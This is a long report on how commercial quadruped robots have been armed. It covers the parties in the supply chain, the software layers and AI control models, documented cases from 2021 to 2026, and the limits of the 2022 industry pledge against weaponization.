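# Responsibility and Technical Safeguards When General-Purpose Robots Are Turned into Weapons

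## How a general-purpose robot becomes an armed one, and who is involved

A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot that its maker sells for many uses and that buyers adapt with their own equipment and software. The best-known kind is the four-legged quadruped, commonly called a robot dog. It can climb stairs, cross rubble and send back pictures, and its flat top has room for extra equipment. Industrial firms use quadrupeds for inspection, and police and security companies use them for patrols. According to heise online's *FIFA World Cup 2026*, the Mexican municipality of Guadalupe planned to use four unarmed quadrupeds, apparently the Go2 model from the Chinese company Unitree, to patrol around World Cup events. Quadrupeds are also cheap. Martina, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, put the price of a Go2 at $1,600 and Unitree's sales at more than 18,000 quadrupeds in the previous year.

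Weaponization means fitting such a robot with a device meant to injure, kill or threaten, or adapting the robot to support such a device. Matthews (2026) reported in *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive* that robot dogs with firearms on their backs accompanied Salvadoran soldiers in Haiti in November 2026. The company that designed the robot often has no part in weaponizing it. Several parties handle the robot and its software before anyone fires the weapon, and most of them never see it.

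### The parties

Component suppliers make the motors, gears, batteries and processors that go into almost anything that moves. After Ben Katz, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the design of the actuators (the motor units that drive the joints) in a small research quadruped, Chinese companies were selling copies within six months, he told Martina. A supplier usually knows which company bought its parts but little about where the finished robots go. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, described a new Nvidia-powered Unitree robot whose armed version had appeared in military drills weeks before. A chip company probably could not have noticed any sign of that use when it sold the chip.

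The maker has far more power. It decides what the robot can carry, which commands it accepts and who may buy it directly, and it keeps some control after the sale if the robot still receives software updates. How much a maker knows about its customers depends on its business. Ghost Robotics, an American company, has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 quadrupeds, mostly to military and government customers, at more than $165,000 each. A company in that position can know who all its buyers are, but one that sells thousands of robots at the price of a laptop would have to build a screening system to know much about its buyers.

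A model developer, which may be the robot's maker or a separate laboratory, trains the AI model that controls or instructs the robot. If the model is hosted, meaning that it stays on the developer's servers and customers use it over a network, the developer can inspect requests and close accounts. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and change it, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

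Many buyers get their robots from resellers, who know them only by a payment and a delivery address. At a Russian arms fair in 2022, an exhibitor showed a robot dog that wore a black fabric cover and carried a rocket launcher. The War Zone's *Russia’s Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022) matched the robot's shape to a Unitree model sold online for as little as $2,700.

The integrator combines the robot with the weapon, and is the first party in the chain who necessarily knows that the robot will be armed. An integrator can be a company, a lone inventor or an army unit. Arms companies often start with a weapon and look for something to carry it. Mobility Engineering's *Robotic Rifle* describes SPUR, a remotely operated rifle from the American firm SWORD, as a series of systems for air, ground, maritime and static platforms. SWORD chose the Vision 60 robot for its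 ability to move over difficult terrain. Ghost Robotics, which makes the Vision 60, was a willing partner, but other makers learn from the news that their robots have been armed.

The last role is the operator, who controls where the finished system goes and whether it fires. One organization can fill two of these roles. In September 2023, US Marines mounted a training rocket launcher on a Unitree Go1, a robot then available on Amazon, and fired it themselves, according to The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher*.

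Prevention is difficult because the parties with the most control over the robot's design know the least about its eventual use, while the integrator and the operator know the intended use and do not want to prevent it.

### The layers of a robot

A modern four-legged robot is built in layers, and different people can change different ones. The bottom layer is the body with its motors. The next is the firmware, the built-in software that runs the motors, sensors and radios. The maker writes the firmware and can replace it through updates.

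The walking controller is the program that works out how hard each leg should push. According to Jiren Parikh, then chief executive of Ghost Robotics, quoted in The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*, the Vision 60 computes the forces on each leg 2,000 times a second and can walk by feel, with its cameras and other external sensors switched off. If someone shoves the robot, the controller corrects for the force. By the same reasoning, it corrects for a load on the robot's back. The calculation doesn't depend on what the load is, so a five-kilogram gun needs much the same correction as a five-kilogram gas detector.

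Makers also supply a software kit, a set of commands that outside programmers can use to make the robot walk, turn, stand or send a camera picture. The kit is a large part of what makes the robot general-purpose. A university can use it to write its own navigation program, an inspection firm can use it to connect its own sensors, and an integrator can use it to connect a weapon.

Some robots have one more layer, a robot foundation model, which is a large model trained on varied data and adaptable to many robots and tasks. The most relevant kind here is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the term to a model called RT-2. RT-2's developers started with a model that had learned to connect pictures with words from web data. They divided robot movements into discrete steps,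 wrote each step as a text token (the unit in which a language model reads and writes), and trained the model further on a mixture of web data and recordings of robots at work. Given a picture and an instruction, the model could then produce a string of tokens that the robot carried out as motion. Newer models often produce continuous movements instead of tokens.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) gives a stricter definition. The model must take images and natural-language instructions as input and generate the control commands itself, while other sensors are optional. A model that only chooses among ready-made skills ("walk forward", "open door") doesn't qualify. This distinction is useful to engineers but less useful for judging safeguards. A general chatbot can also direct a robot by choosing among those skills through the software kit, so rules on model access have to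 cover both kinds of model.

Speed determines where such a model can run. Large models run only a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. Developers close this gap by having the model produce a chunk of future actions each time it runs. For example, if a model runs five times a second and the robot needs fifty commands a second, each chunk must contain at least ten actions. Developers may also split the work between a remote server and the robot. If part of the model runs on the developer's server, the developer can cut off access to it, which isn't possible when the whole model runs on the robot.

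Most buyers of a robot foundation model must fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new data, before they can use it. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) reports that practical use requires fine-tuning, and that these models work without it only when the task closely resembles their training data, down to the robot and the camera position. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes fine-tuning as an efficient and cheap way to adapt a general model to a particular robot, task and setting. Because nearly every honest customer fine-tunes, a developer cannot treat fine-tuning by strangers as a warning sign.

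### Three degrees of integration

How closely the weapon and the robot's software are joined varies a great deal, and three degrees are worth keeping apart.

In the least integrated arrangement, the robot only carries the weapon, and the operator fires it through a separate link. The robot's firmware registers the extra weight and perhaps a jolt, but it never handles the command to fire. Among the well-described examples, the Marines' Go1 comes closest to this. An officer mentioned a "remote trigger mechanism" on the weapon, and the mount had its own camera, but it is unclear from The War Zone's account whether the trigger used any of the robot's software.

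A connected weapon exchanges signals with the robot's software. Ghost Robotics' manipulator arm, which opens doors and picks up small objects, is a harmless example of this kind of connection. "In the software, it shows up as a fifth leg," the company's Gavin Kenneally told The Robot Report. The robot's movements can therefore take account of the arm. An integrator who wants the robot to brace or turn as a weapon is aimed would want a similar connection, but that connection also means the maker's software can detect, record or refuse the weapon.

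At the third degree, a learned model helps to find, follow or aim at a target. Onyx Industries, an American integrator, supplied a weapon module for two Vision 60 robots that the Marines' special operations command was evaluating. In *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators* (Altman and Parken, 2024), a company representative says the module scans for people, vehicles and drones, locks on and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. The command replied that it was not fielding the capability and that Onyx's remarks might describe the company's products better than the Marines' plans. According to dev.ua's *Pentagon tests CODiAQ assault dog robots with artificial intelligence*, Skyborne Technologies' CODiAQ also uses the Vision 60, with Skyborne's own AI software handling the targeting and an operator giving the command to fire.

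In both systems the targeting AI came from the integrator. Neither account mentions a vision-language-action model or a chatbot from an outside laboratory, so a usage rule written by such a laboratory would not have applied. The third degree also does not require the second. A module with its own camera, processor and model can ride on a robot whose software detects only the added weight, which leaves the robot's maker in the same position as with a carried weapon. Whether a lock in the robot can work depends on whether anything about the weapon passes through the robot's software, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

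A robot can also support an attack without carrying a weapon. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) describes a British Army exercise in Kenya in which two tracked Gereon vehicles from ARX Robotics acted as forward scouts, linked to a targeting network and to attack drones. Those are military machines, but a commercial quadruped with an ordinary camera could do the same job in a more limited way. A safeguard that looks for a mounted gun would not detect this use.

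### Where someone upstream can intervene

Someone other than the integrator or operator can intervene at five points: when the maker designs the robot, when somebody sells it, while it is in use, when a developer grants access to a model, and after harm occurs. Intervening after harm is too late for the victim, but the prospect of paying damages may change what companies do at the other four points. The degree of integration limits what each intervention can achieve.

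| Point | Who can act | Weapon only carried | Weapon connected to the robot's software | Learned model helps to aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Maker | Very little; the software registers only a load | Can block or log the connection | Only if aiming uses the robot's own cameras or commands |
| Sale | Maker, reseller | Can refuse a buyer whose purpose is known | The same | The same |
| Use | Maker | Can end support or updates once someone reports the weapon | Can also act on the robot's own records | Depends on whether the weapon module is self-contained |
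| Model access | Model developer | None, unless a hosted model steers the robot | The same | Can cut off a hosted model; cannot recall downloaded weights or reach the integrator's own model |
| After harm | Courts, regulators | Possible, though the robot's records may show the route and not the shot | Possible, with better records | Possible, with more parties to blame |

Screening by the seller is the only safeguard before harm occurs that doesn't depend on how the weapon is wired, because the seller assesses the buyer. Resellers weaken this safeguard more than any other. Locks built into the robot stay in place however many times it is resold, but a separate trigger bypasses them.

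### Private people, states and purpose-built machines

Who arms a robot matters as much as how they do it. ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, a 2022 pledge by six robotics companies and organisations, objects to "makeshift efforts" by a small number of people, but not to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. A private person who arms a robot may be breaking the law and can lose access to sellers and software, whereas a government writes the law, has its own engineers and can buy through contractors. The government body involved is not always an army. OECD's *Armed AI Robot Dogs Deployed for Crime Control in Zacatecas, Mexico* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists robot dogs with assault rifles that a Mexican state government acquired for law enforcement.

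Both states and private actors can produce makeshift or purpose-built armed robots. The Marines converted a shop-bought Go1, and the Haitian case may be another state conversion. Salvadoran officials have not named the manufacturer, but Alvy (2026), in *Perros robóticos con fusiles*, identifies the machines as Unitree Go2s.

Purpose-built military robots are a separate class. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes an engagement in Donetsk in which Ukrainian operators killed five Russian soldiers with aerial drones and two ground vehicles that carried large-calibre machine guns. Those vehicles had not been converted from a peaceful use, so a safeguard against conversion would not apply to them.

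The Vision 60 falls between the two classes. Ghost Robotics markets it for industrial as well as military work, and its payloads are modular. HeliOps (2026) reports that Skyborne's $6.5 million US government contract covers 14 CODiAQ robots and 28 weapon payloads. The underlying robot is still general-purpose, but Ghost Robotics sells mainly to armed forces and has partnered with a weapons company, so a lock against weapons would exclude some of its own customers.

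## Documented cases of armed quadrupeds

In October 2021, Ghost Robotics showed a Vision 60 robot dog with a rifle in a pod on its back at the annual trade show of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. The military news site Task & Purpose calls it the first publicly available example of a weapon formally attached to a robot of this kind, though an art group had mounted a paintball gun on Boston Dynamics' Spot earlier that year. Since then, armed quadrupeds have appeared at a firing range, a Russian arms fair, a US Marine Corps test and a Chinese college sports field. They have also appeared in many Chinese army drills and, in November 2026, beside Salvadoran soldiers in Haiti.

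Most of the evidence is footage. Officials rarely name the robot, so observers identify it by its head shape, size or logo, and some of these identifications are much weaker than others.

### Trade shows and a firing range, 2021 and 2022

In the first case, the companies identified the robot themselves. SWORD Defense (2021) described its SPUR rifle system as the product of a partnership with Ghost Robotics, meant for armed forces and "not intended for commercial applications". Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* reports that Ghost Robotics' display at the show listed "lethality" among the robot's uses, along with perimeter security and bomb disposal.

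It is less clear how closely the rifle and the robot work together. According to SWORD, a trained service member loads the weapon, fires it and makes it safe from a control station over an encrypted link, and the system cannot act without that person. The War Zone observed that the pod appeared to have its own sight, which would fit a weapon that the robot merely carries. But SWORD also said it chose the Vision 60 partly for "adaptive articulation for stable targeting", which suggests that the robot's posture helps steady the aim.

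Ghost Robotics responded to the publicity by stressing human control. It told The War Zone that it had not supplied the product card then in circulation and that an operator fully controlled the weapon. On 19 October it added, in an update to the Popular Science article, that the robot used its limited autonomy only to avoid obstacles and follow waypoints. The company was addressing concern about machines that choose their own targets, and did not consider mounting a rifle on the robot something to apologise for. SWORD's president, Jeremy Elrod, later told Fortune (2023) that the armed robot was for sale only to military clients and was "many, many years" away from police use, if police ever used it at all. Roaten (2023) reported that by July 2023 the US Army was exploring a Vision 60 with one of its new infantry rifles.

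The next case involved no arms company. In March 2022 Alexander Atamanov, a Russian-born inventor who founded a personal-aircraft business in California, posted a video of a robot dog firing a submachine gun at standing targets. The War Zone's *This Submachine Gun-Equipped Robot Dog Goes Full John Wick At Shooting Range* identified the robot by its likeness to a Unitree model that cost about $3,000. The War Zone also found a photograph of Atamanov with a seemingly identical machine, which he said was taken in Moscow that February, but could not establish where the shooting took place. The gun had its own camera behind the sight and an antenna near the stock, so the robot was probably just carrying it.

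In late July 2022, Unitree tweeted a general statement that it opposed any refit "harmful or potentially harmful for human beings" and that it made and sold only civilian products, according to Vumetric's *Russian military uses Chinese drones and bots in combat, over manufacturers' protests* (2022). The company therefore knew that people might arm its robots a few weeks before the best-known case.

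That case was the M-81, the shrouded robot with a rocket launcher at Russia's Army-2022 fair, which opened on 15 August. The War Zone's identification of it as a Unitree product, described earlier, is well supported. The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog* identified the Go1 by its octagonal head and front cameras, visible through the cover. The exhibitor was a Russian engineering company founded that April and registered at an ordinary apartment building in St Petersburg. Its spokesperson attributed the robot's doglike appearance to "bionics", The Moscow Times (2022) reported. The developers did not comment on the likeness to the Go1. However, a statement in the Russian technology press, relayed by Vumetric, acknowledged that the M-81 used "Chinese technologies" and gave the cost as one million roubles.

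It is doubtful that the M-81 was a usable weapon, and it may have been little more than a prop. The robot walked, sat and approached visitors at the fair, but the footage did not show it firing, and The War Zone questioned whether it could aim the launcher or withstand the recoil. The Insider pointed out that the Go1 was rated to carry 3 kilograms and put the loaded launcher at 4.7 kilograms, although The Moscow Times put it at no more than 3. Video bloggers in the United States had already tried guns on a Go1 and found that recoil, or sometimes just the weight of the gun, could knock it over. The M-81 is still good evidence about supply, because a new company with no visible record had obtained the robot and put a military label on it.

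Unitree's co-founder Chen Li said that the company had not known about this use and did not support military applications. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022), Unitree could not trace where the robot had come from and blamed resellers. This is plausible because anyone could order a Go1 through AliExpress. There was also a dedicated Russian reseller, whose parent company supplied computers to the interior ministry, although The Insider did not show that the reseller had handled this particular robot.

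Task & Purpose also covered a video of a drone delivering a robot dog carrying a machine gun. The video is weak evidence because a staged delivery doesn't show who made the robot or whether the gun worked.

### The Marines' launcher and a flamethrower for sale

The official US Marine Corps photo caption *U.S. Marines test fire the M72 LAW with a Robotic Goat* (Marty, 2023) records a rocket-launcher test on 9 September 2023 at Twentynine Palms, California. Scientists from the Office of Naval Research took part. The Marines called the robot a goat and did not name its maker, but reporters, including those at Army Recognition, identified it from the pictures as a Go1. BroBible gave its Amazon price as $4,899.

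The caption describes a test of the goat's "ability to acquire and prosecute targets", which suggests that the robot itself was being tested. OODA Loop's *U.S. Marines Test Robot Dog Armed With A Rocket Launcher* says the demonstration was mainly about a remote trigger called Kairos, and the robot only carried the launcher. This account fits the separate mount and camera better. If it is right, the Marines needed nothing from Unitree except a robot that could walk and stand still. There is no known response from Unitree to this test.

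The US Army also wanted Unitree robots that month. Martina found that it had obtained a waiver from buy-American rules to buy two Go2s, because American firms did not offer enough alternatives "of a satisfactory quality". Reuters could not establish whether the Army bought them, and Martina's account does not connect the two robots with weapons.

The Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower from the American company Throwflame, is the only one of these cases marketed to private customers. BroBible joked in its article on the Marines' test that readers would already own one. Little else is confirmed, including which company made the underlying robot and whether that company responded. The case still matters for judging safeguards because an integrator that sells finished products needs a steady supply of robots, and a manufacturer is more likely to notice repeated orders than a hobbyist's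 single purchase.

### Unitree robots in Chinese exercises, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, a yearly exercise with Cambodia. The state broadcaster CCTV showed them on 25 May. One weighed about 15 kilograms and the other about 50, according to *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* (Majumdar). The smaller one scouted a mock street under remote control and sent back pictures. The larger one could also strike targets, and it must be the 110-pound (50-kilogram) robot that *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) describes firing an automatic rifle.

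Reports disagree about whether the armed robot was a Go2 or a B1, Unitree's larger industrial model, probably because two robots were present. Martina describes the robot with the rifle as a modified B1. Kharon, an American research firm, also places B1s at the exercise in a July 2025 investigation of Unitree. Neither explains how it identified the model, but the robot's weight fits a B1 better, since the Go series is small enough to sell as a companion. hi-tech.ua's *China also introduced a robot dog with a machine gun* says only that Unitree might have been the supplier. The armed robot was therefore most likely a B1. Nobody has published how the rifle was connected to it.

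In Sky News' *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most*, Unitree's marketing manager, Duke Huang, said, "We learnt about this from the internet, just like everyone else." He said the company could not control what buyers did with the robot but was "thinking about how to prohibit military use in the future". Unitree had signed a pledge against weaponization nearly two years earlier.

In April 2025 the PLA released a propaganda film titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". According to Kharon, the film shows a robot with an automatic rifle on its back running beside soldiers and hitting a target, followed by a close-up of the Go2 logo. The logo is the best identification in any of the Chinese cases, though the close-up could show a different robot from the armed one. Martina says only that state television has featured Go2s alongside Chinese troops.

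On 2 July 2025 the Chongqing Vocational College of Intelligent Engineering, set up by the local government and the technology company Huawei, posted pictures of a military training event that included two armed Unitree robots. One carried a rifle, and the other launched a rocket across an athletics field and set a target on fire while the audience cheered. State media said that students, teachers and a military training team had developed the demonstration jointly. This is a rare case in which the groups that armed the robots are publicly identified, and they include members of a vocational college, the kind of customer robot makers want.

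Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about the exercises or its sales. In an August 2025 statement quoted by War on the Rocks, it said that it had "always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. War on the Rocks accepts this as more or less true but considers it a problem, because it means the Chinese state can bring a company's products to the army without an order, a contract or the company's consent.

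Unitree's silence, like its denials, should be treated with caution. In March 2025 China introduced new rules on what anyone may publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the PLA's use of its robots, it could not lawfully disclose it. Kharon found it unclear how the PLA had obtained the robots, although Unitree's sales to universities with defence ties suggest one route. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) says that Unitree confirmed supplying PLA formations through such universities, but it cites the Kharon investigation, in which Unitree confirmed nothing.

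### The Robot Wolf

Chinese media also call some armed quadrupeds "robot wolves". Unlike converted Unitree products, the Robot Wolf was designed as a military machine. Its maker, Wuba Intelligent Technology, belongs to a research institute of China South Industries Group, a state-owned defence conglomerate, according to a second Kharon investigation, from 2026. The robot can carry miniature missiles and grenade launchers. CCTV says that the latest version can identify and aim at targets by itself, leaving only the final decision to strike to a human. If that is accurate, the Wolf is at the third degree of integration, with a learned model or something like it helping to aim, and its maker intended this.

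Press reports often fail to distinguish between the two kinds. Khomenko's *China Deploys Armed Robotic Dogs in Live-Fire Drills Near Russia's Border* describes a July 2025 drill in which the PLA's 76th Group Army used "robotic dogs" carrying automatic rifles. Younten lists a drill by the same formation in the same month and identifies the robots as Wolves. Militarnyi's *Chinese Military Tested Robotic Dogs in an Offensive* (2025) also uses the term "robotic dogs", but says they first appeared at the 2024 Airshow China, where Younten says the Wolf was shown publicly. Assuming that every armed "dog" in a Chinese drill is a Unitree would therefore badly overstate that company's involvement.

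Younten's dated list of drills in western China records which platform did what. In a March 2025 drill in the mountains of southern Xinjiang, Wolves carried the rifles while modified Go2s handled logistics and reconnaissance. Younten describes this as the general division of labour in the region, with militarily modified Unitree robots mostly hauling and scouting while Wolves fight. In October 2025, Wolves with rifles and rocket launchers led a mock beach landing. The Go2 in the propaganda film is an exception to this pattern, unless it was used mainly for filming.

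Kharon found a tenuous link between Unitree and the Wolf. Baweitong, a transport-data firm, signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba in February 2026 and released a firefighting robot dog with Unitree in March. This shared partner is a reason to ask whether Baweitong passes anything between the two companies, but it is not evidence that the Wolf contains Unitree's technology.

### The drills of 2026 and the deployment in Haiti

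Armed quadrupeds appeared in Chinese military media for much of 2026. In February, a brigade of the 77th Group Army trained on high ground with robot dogs carrying assault rifles, according to the unit's social media account, which Younten cites. In March, CCTV showed Wolves in an urban drill. 24 Канал's *Робопси та безпілотники попереду, далі* (2026) found that a video circulating online in late July, which appeared to show robots leading a new assault, was old footage that the state broadcaster CGTN had published on 19 April. The Ukrainian outlet added that nobody could tell from the footage how autonomous the robots were.

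One entry in Younten's list is especially doubtful. In April, a unit in Tibet tested a quadruped carrying what Younten calls an acoustic weapon, meant to drive hidden opponents into the open. But the headline of the Chinese article that Younten cites puts "directional sonic weapon" in quotation marks, followed by a question mark. The headline then describes a robotic wolf with a big loudspeaker that plays the signal to charge for its own side's soldiers.

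In June, Chinese and Mongolian troops used armed "robotic wolves" in a live-fire exercise, according to CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026). CGTN does not name the model. In TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'*, Udinmwen says it was Unitree's AS2-W, a 25-kilogram robot with wheels on its legs. The article gives no basis for the match and at one point refers only to "similar robotic platforms". Without a clear picture or a visible logo, the use of an armed AS2-W remains unconfirmed. Unitree has also not confirmed the headline's claim that the robot has an Nvidia processor. In its promotional video for the AS2-W, the company asks everyone to use the robot "in a friendly and safe manner".

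In the latest drill, in November, a brigade of the 78th Group Army fired live rounds from remote-controlled robot dogs at an outdoor range, according to the Chinese photo report *机器狗扛枪射击太帅了，机器狗扛枪实弹射击最新画面* (2026). The report does not name the robot model.

As Younten acknowledges, the footage in all these sources comes from state media and army accounts, outsiders cannot check it, and it may exaggerate what the robots can do. Younten also cites RAND research that found that many ordinary PLA units lack the skill and confidence to use autonomous systems in real operations. A filmed drill is good evidence that a robot can carry a rifle and that an army wants people to know it, but it reveals little about how many such robots exist.

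The closest documented case to combat use is in Haiti, where the Salvadoran robots described in the previous section accompanied soldiers in an offensive. Their presence does not establish that they fired at anyone, and Alvy is the only source that identifies them as Go2s.

Apart from Haiti, none of these accounts documents a quadruped firing a weapon in combat, and none documents an injury. The M-81 was a trade-fair exhibit, although Vumetric's headline puts Chinese "bots" in combat. In August 2026 Martina wrote that walking robots were not yet widely deployed on battlefields, and analysts told Kharon in 2025 that machines like Unitree's probably had limited use there for now. Wheeled and tracked ground robots are much further along in battlefield use. According to 24 Канал, Ukraine's had carried out tens of thousands of real missions while China's robots were still on the training ground.

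### Who armed the robots, and what the makers could have known

The table leaves out the Thermonator, whose underlying robot is unconfirmed, and the drills with Wolves or unnamed models.

| Date | Robot and basis for naming it | Weapon | Who armed it | Connection to the robot | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2021 | Vision 60; companies' announcement | Rifle | SWORD, with Ghost Robotics | Remote operator; details unpublished | Stressed human control |
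| Mar 2022 | Unitree type; likeness | Submachine gun | A private inventor | Probably only carried | General statement in July |
| Aug 2022 | Go1; head and cameras | Rocket launcher | A new Russian company | Unknown; perhaps a prop | Could not trace it; blamed resellers |
| Sept 2023 | Go1; photographs | Rocket launcher | US Marines | Separate remote trigger | None found |
| May 2024 | Probably B1; weight fits | Rifle | Apparently the PLA | Unknown | Learned of it online |
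| Apr 2025 | Go2; logo | Rifle | Apparently the PLA | Unknown | Blamed third parties in August |
| July 2025 | Unitree; model not given | Rifle and rocket launcher | A college and a military training team | Unknown | The same August statement |
| Nov 2026 | Go2; one journalist | Firearms | Apparently Salvadoran forces | Unknown | None found |

Every row except Atamanov's involves armed forces, or people working with them or hoping to sell to them. The armed robot dogs in Zacatecas, Mexico, also involved the police. The fear that a lone individual will arm a robot dog has some basis, since Atamanov, a private inventor, did it with a machine that cost a few thousand dollars.

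Ghost Robotics is the only maker that certainly knew beforehand that its robot would be armed, because it was a partner in the project. There is no evidence that Unitree knew what the buyer of any particular robot intended. It may have had no practical way to find out with the M-81 and the Marines' Go1, since anyone could order those models online. Unitree has less of an excuse in the college's case if it sold the robots to the college directly, because a seller can ask an institution what it wants them for. How the college got them is not public.

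The dates are evidence that Unitree knew some customers would arm its robots. It publicly objected to harmful refits in July 2022. All the later cases in the table came after that objection, and the last three also came after its marketing manager said the company was considering how to prohibit military use. By 2025, Unitree could not claim to be surprised by an armed Go2, even if it had never heard of the person who armed it.

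Scale explains part of the difference between the two makers. At its 2025 rate of more than 18,000 quadrupeds a year, Unitree sells as many in about three weeks as Ghost Robotics has ever shipped. The cases before Haiti involve seven armed machines that look like Unitree's. The true number is surely higher, since people who arm robots do not always film them. But even a hundred times as many would be a small share of a few years' sales. To identify the people arming its robots, Unitree would have to find a handful of buyers among tens of thousands, many of whom never deal with the company.

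## The 2022 industry pledge and what makers owe

On 6 October 2022, six robotics organisations published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Open Robotics from the United States, Clearpath Robotics from Canada, ANYbotics from Switzerland and Unitree from China. Five of them make robots, and the sixth, Open Robotics, maintains the Robot Operating System, free software that many research and commercial robots use.

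Boston Dynamics says it led the coalition. Open Robotics said the letter followed a year of discussion, so the talks began at about the time SWORD showed its rifle on a Vision 60. The signatories had a commercial reason to act as well as a moral one. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* quotes Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, as saying that society would accept the technology only if the public could trust it. Some signatories also had a more direct worry because, according to The Robot Report, their own robots had appeared in that year's videos of people strapping guns to machines.

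Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* correctly calls the letter non-binding. The letter has no definitions, deadlines, reporting duties, penalties or contact for outside complaints. The value of each promise therefore depends on whether anyone could notice a company breaking it.

### What the signatories promised

The signatories' first promise was not to weaponize their own "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics. A signatory would break this promise by mounting a gun on one of its robots, or by writing aiming software for a gun someone else had mounted. Outsiders would have a fair chance of finding out, because companies show weapons to buyers and government contracts leave public records. None of the documented cases involves a signatory arming its own robot.

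The letter's weak point is that it never defines "general purpose", as Ghost Robotics' *Robots in the Real World* points out. A signatory could design a separate military model and call it special-purpose without breaking the pledge. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, raised the same problem within days. In its *Robotics industry takes a stand*, Catherine Connolly welcomed the letter as progress but noted that the companies could still work with armies and police on other kinds of robots.

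Connolly also pointed to Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. Another Hyundai subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a walking "defense robot" with unmanned weapon systems, and had described a second military robot, with wheels on its legs, as based on Boston Dynamics' Spot. Connolly did not claim that Boston Dynamics had helped with either robot, or that the second carried a weapon. But Hyundai did not sign the letter, and a subsidiary's promise does not bind its parent or sister companies.

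The signatories also promised not to support others who weaponize their robots. Ghost Robotics' partnership with SWORD would have broken this promise if Ghost had signed it. The letter doesn't settle whether less direct help, such as spare parts or firmware updates, counts as support. If an army orders spare legs after the maker has learned from the news that the army armed one of the maker's robots, supplying them looks like support because the maker knows what they are for. A routine firmware update sent automatically to every robot probably isn't support, though that is harder to argue if the maker could have withheld the update from the armed robot and chose not to.

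The signatories asked more of the rest of the industry than they promised to do themselves. They called on others not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons, but their own pledge omits "enable". This may be loose drafting, but it matters because a flat back and an open software kit make a robot much easier for others to arm. Open Robotics could hardly have promised not to enable weaponization, since its software licences let anyone use the software for any purpose.

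People armed Unitree robots after the company signed the pledge. This reflects badly on the pledge but does not prove that Unitree broke it, because someone would have to show that Unitree helped. Only a maker's sales and service records would show whether it had supported an integrator, and no signatory appears to have opened those records to outsiders.

The signatories also promise to review customers' intended applications carefully "when possible". Boston Dynamics says it talks to prospective customers about their plans and stays in touch after the sale. This is believable because Spot starts at $75,000 (Cox, 2026, *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots*), and a purchase of that size usually involves a salesperson. Buying a Unitree Go2 online doesn't. Because the promise applies only "when possible", Unitree could keep it while hardly ever reviewing customers' plans,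 even though the company chose to sell its robots in a way that makes review so difficult.

A maker would clearly break the promise if it had a plain warning about a buyer and sold anyway. To detect a subtler breach, an outsider would need to know how many applications the maker had reviewed and how many it had refused, and none of the six seems to publish those numbers. Soon after the letter came out, Military Times (2022) called it an open question whether anyone would adhere to it, and for this clause nobody outside the companies can answer that question.

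The last promise was to "explore the development of technological features" that could reduce the risk. Any exploration, even a meeting, would keep this promise, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is exploring in private or doing nothing.

Four years later, no signatory appears to have published a design, a test result or an account of ideas it had rejected. Boston Dynamics' page on the pledge covers its sales policy and conversations with customers but describes no such feature. In May 2024, Unitree's marketing manager was still thinking about how to prohibit military use.

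The letter's call for legislation has had more visible follow-through. According to IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics’ Brendan Schulman on AI-enabled Robot Ethics* (2024), Boston Dynamics helped introduce bills on weaponized general-purpose robots in three American states. Schulman, the company's head of policy, also discussed misuse of such robots on a United Nations podcast that spring (UNODA's *Fourth episode of the Responsible AI for Peace and Security Podcast*, 2024).

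Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reports that a draft standard the Chinese government was pressing for in late 2026 asks for humanoid robots to have tamper-proof identities. An identity that survives resale would not stop anyone from mounting a gun on a robot. But if the rule also covered quadrupeds, it would help with the problem Unitree described in 2022, when it could not trace the robot dog at the Russian arms fair.

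### The exception for governments

After the promises, the signatories added that they were not objecting to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, took this to mean that the companies still saw a use for armed robots, but not in private hands. "Existing technologies" could also mean only the drones, missiles and other weapons that governments already had, in which case the statement does not permit anyone to arm a Spot.

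The narrower reading fits the rest of the letter better. The promise not to weaponize makes no exception for government customers, and Boston Dynamics says without qualification that it prohibits weaponization, while offering to work with police and armed forces. Still, the sentence was odd to include. The signatories made a point of saying that their complaint was not about armed forces, but armed forces, or people working with them, armed most of the robots in the documented cases.

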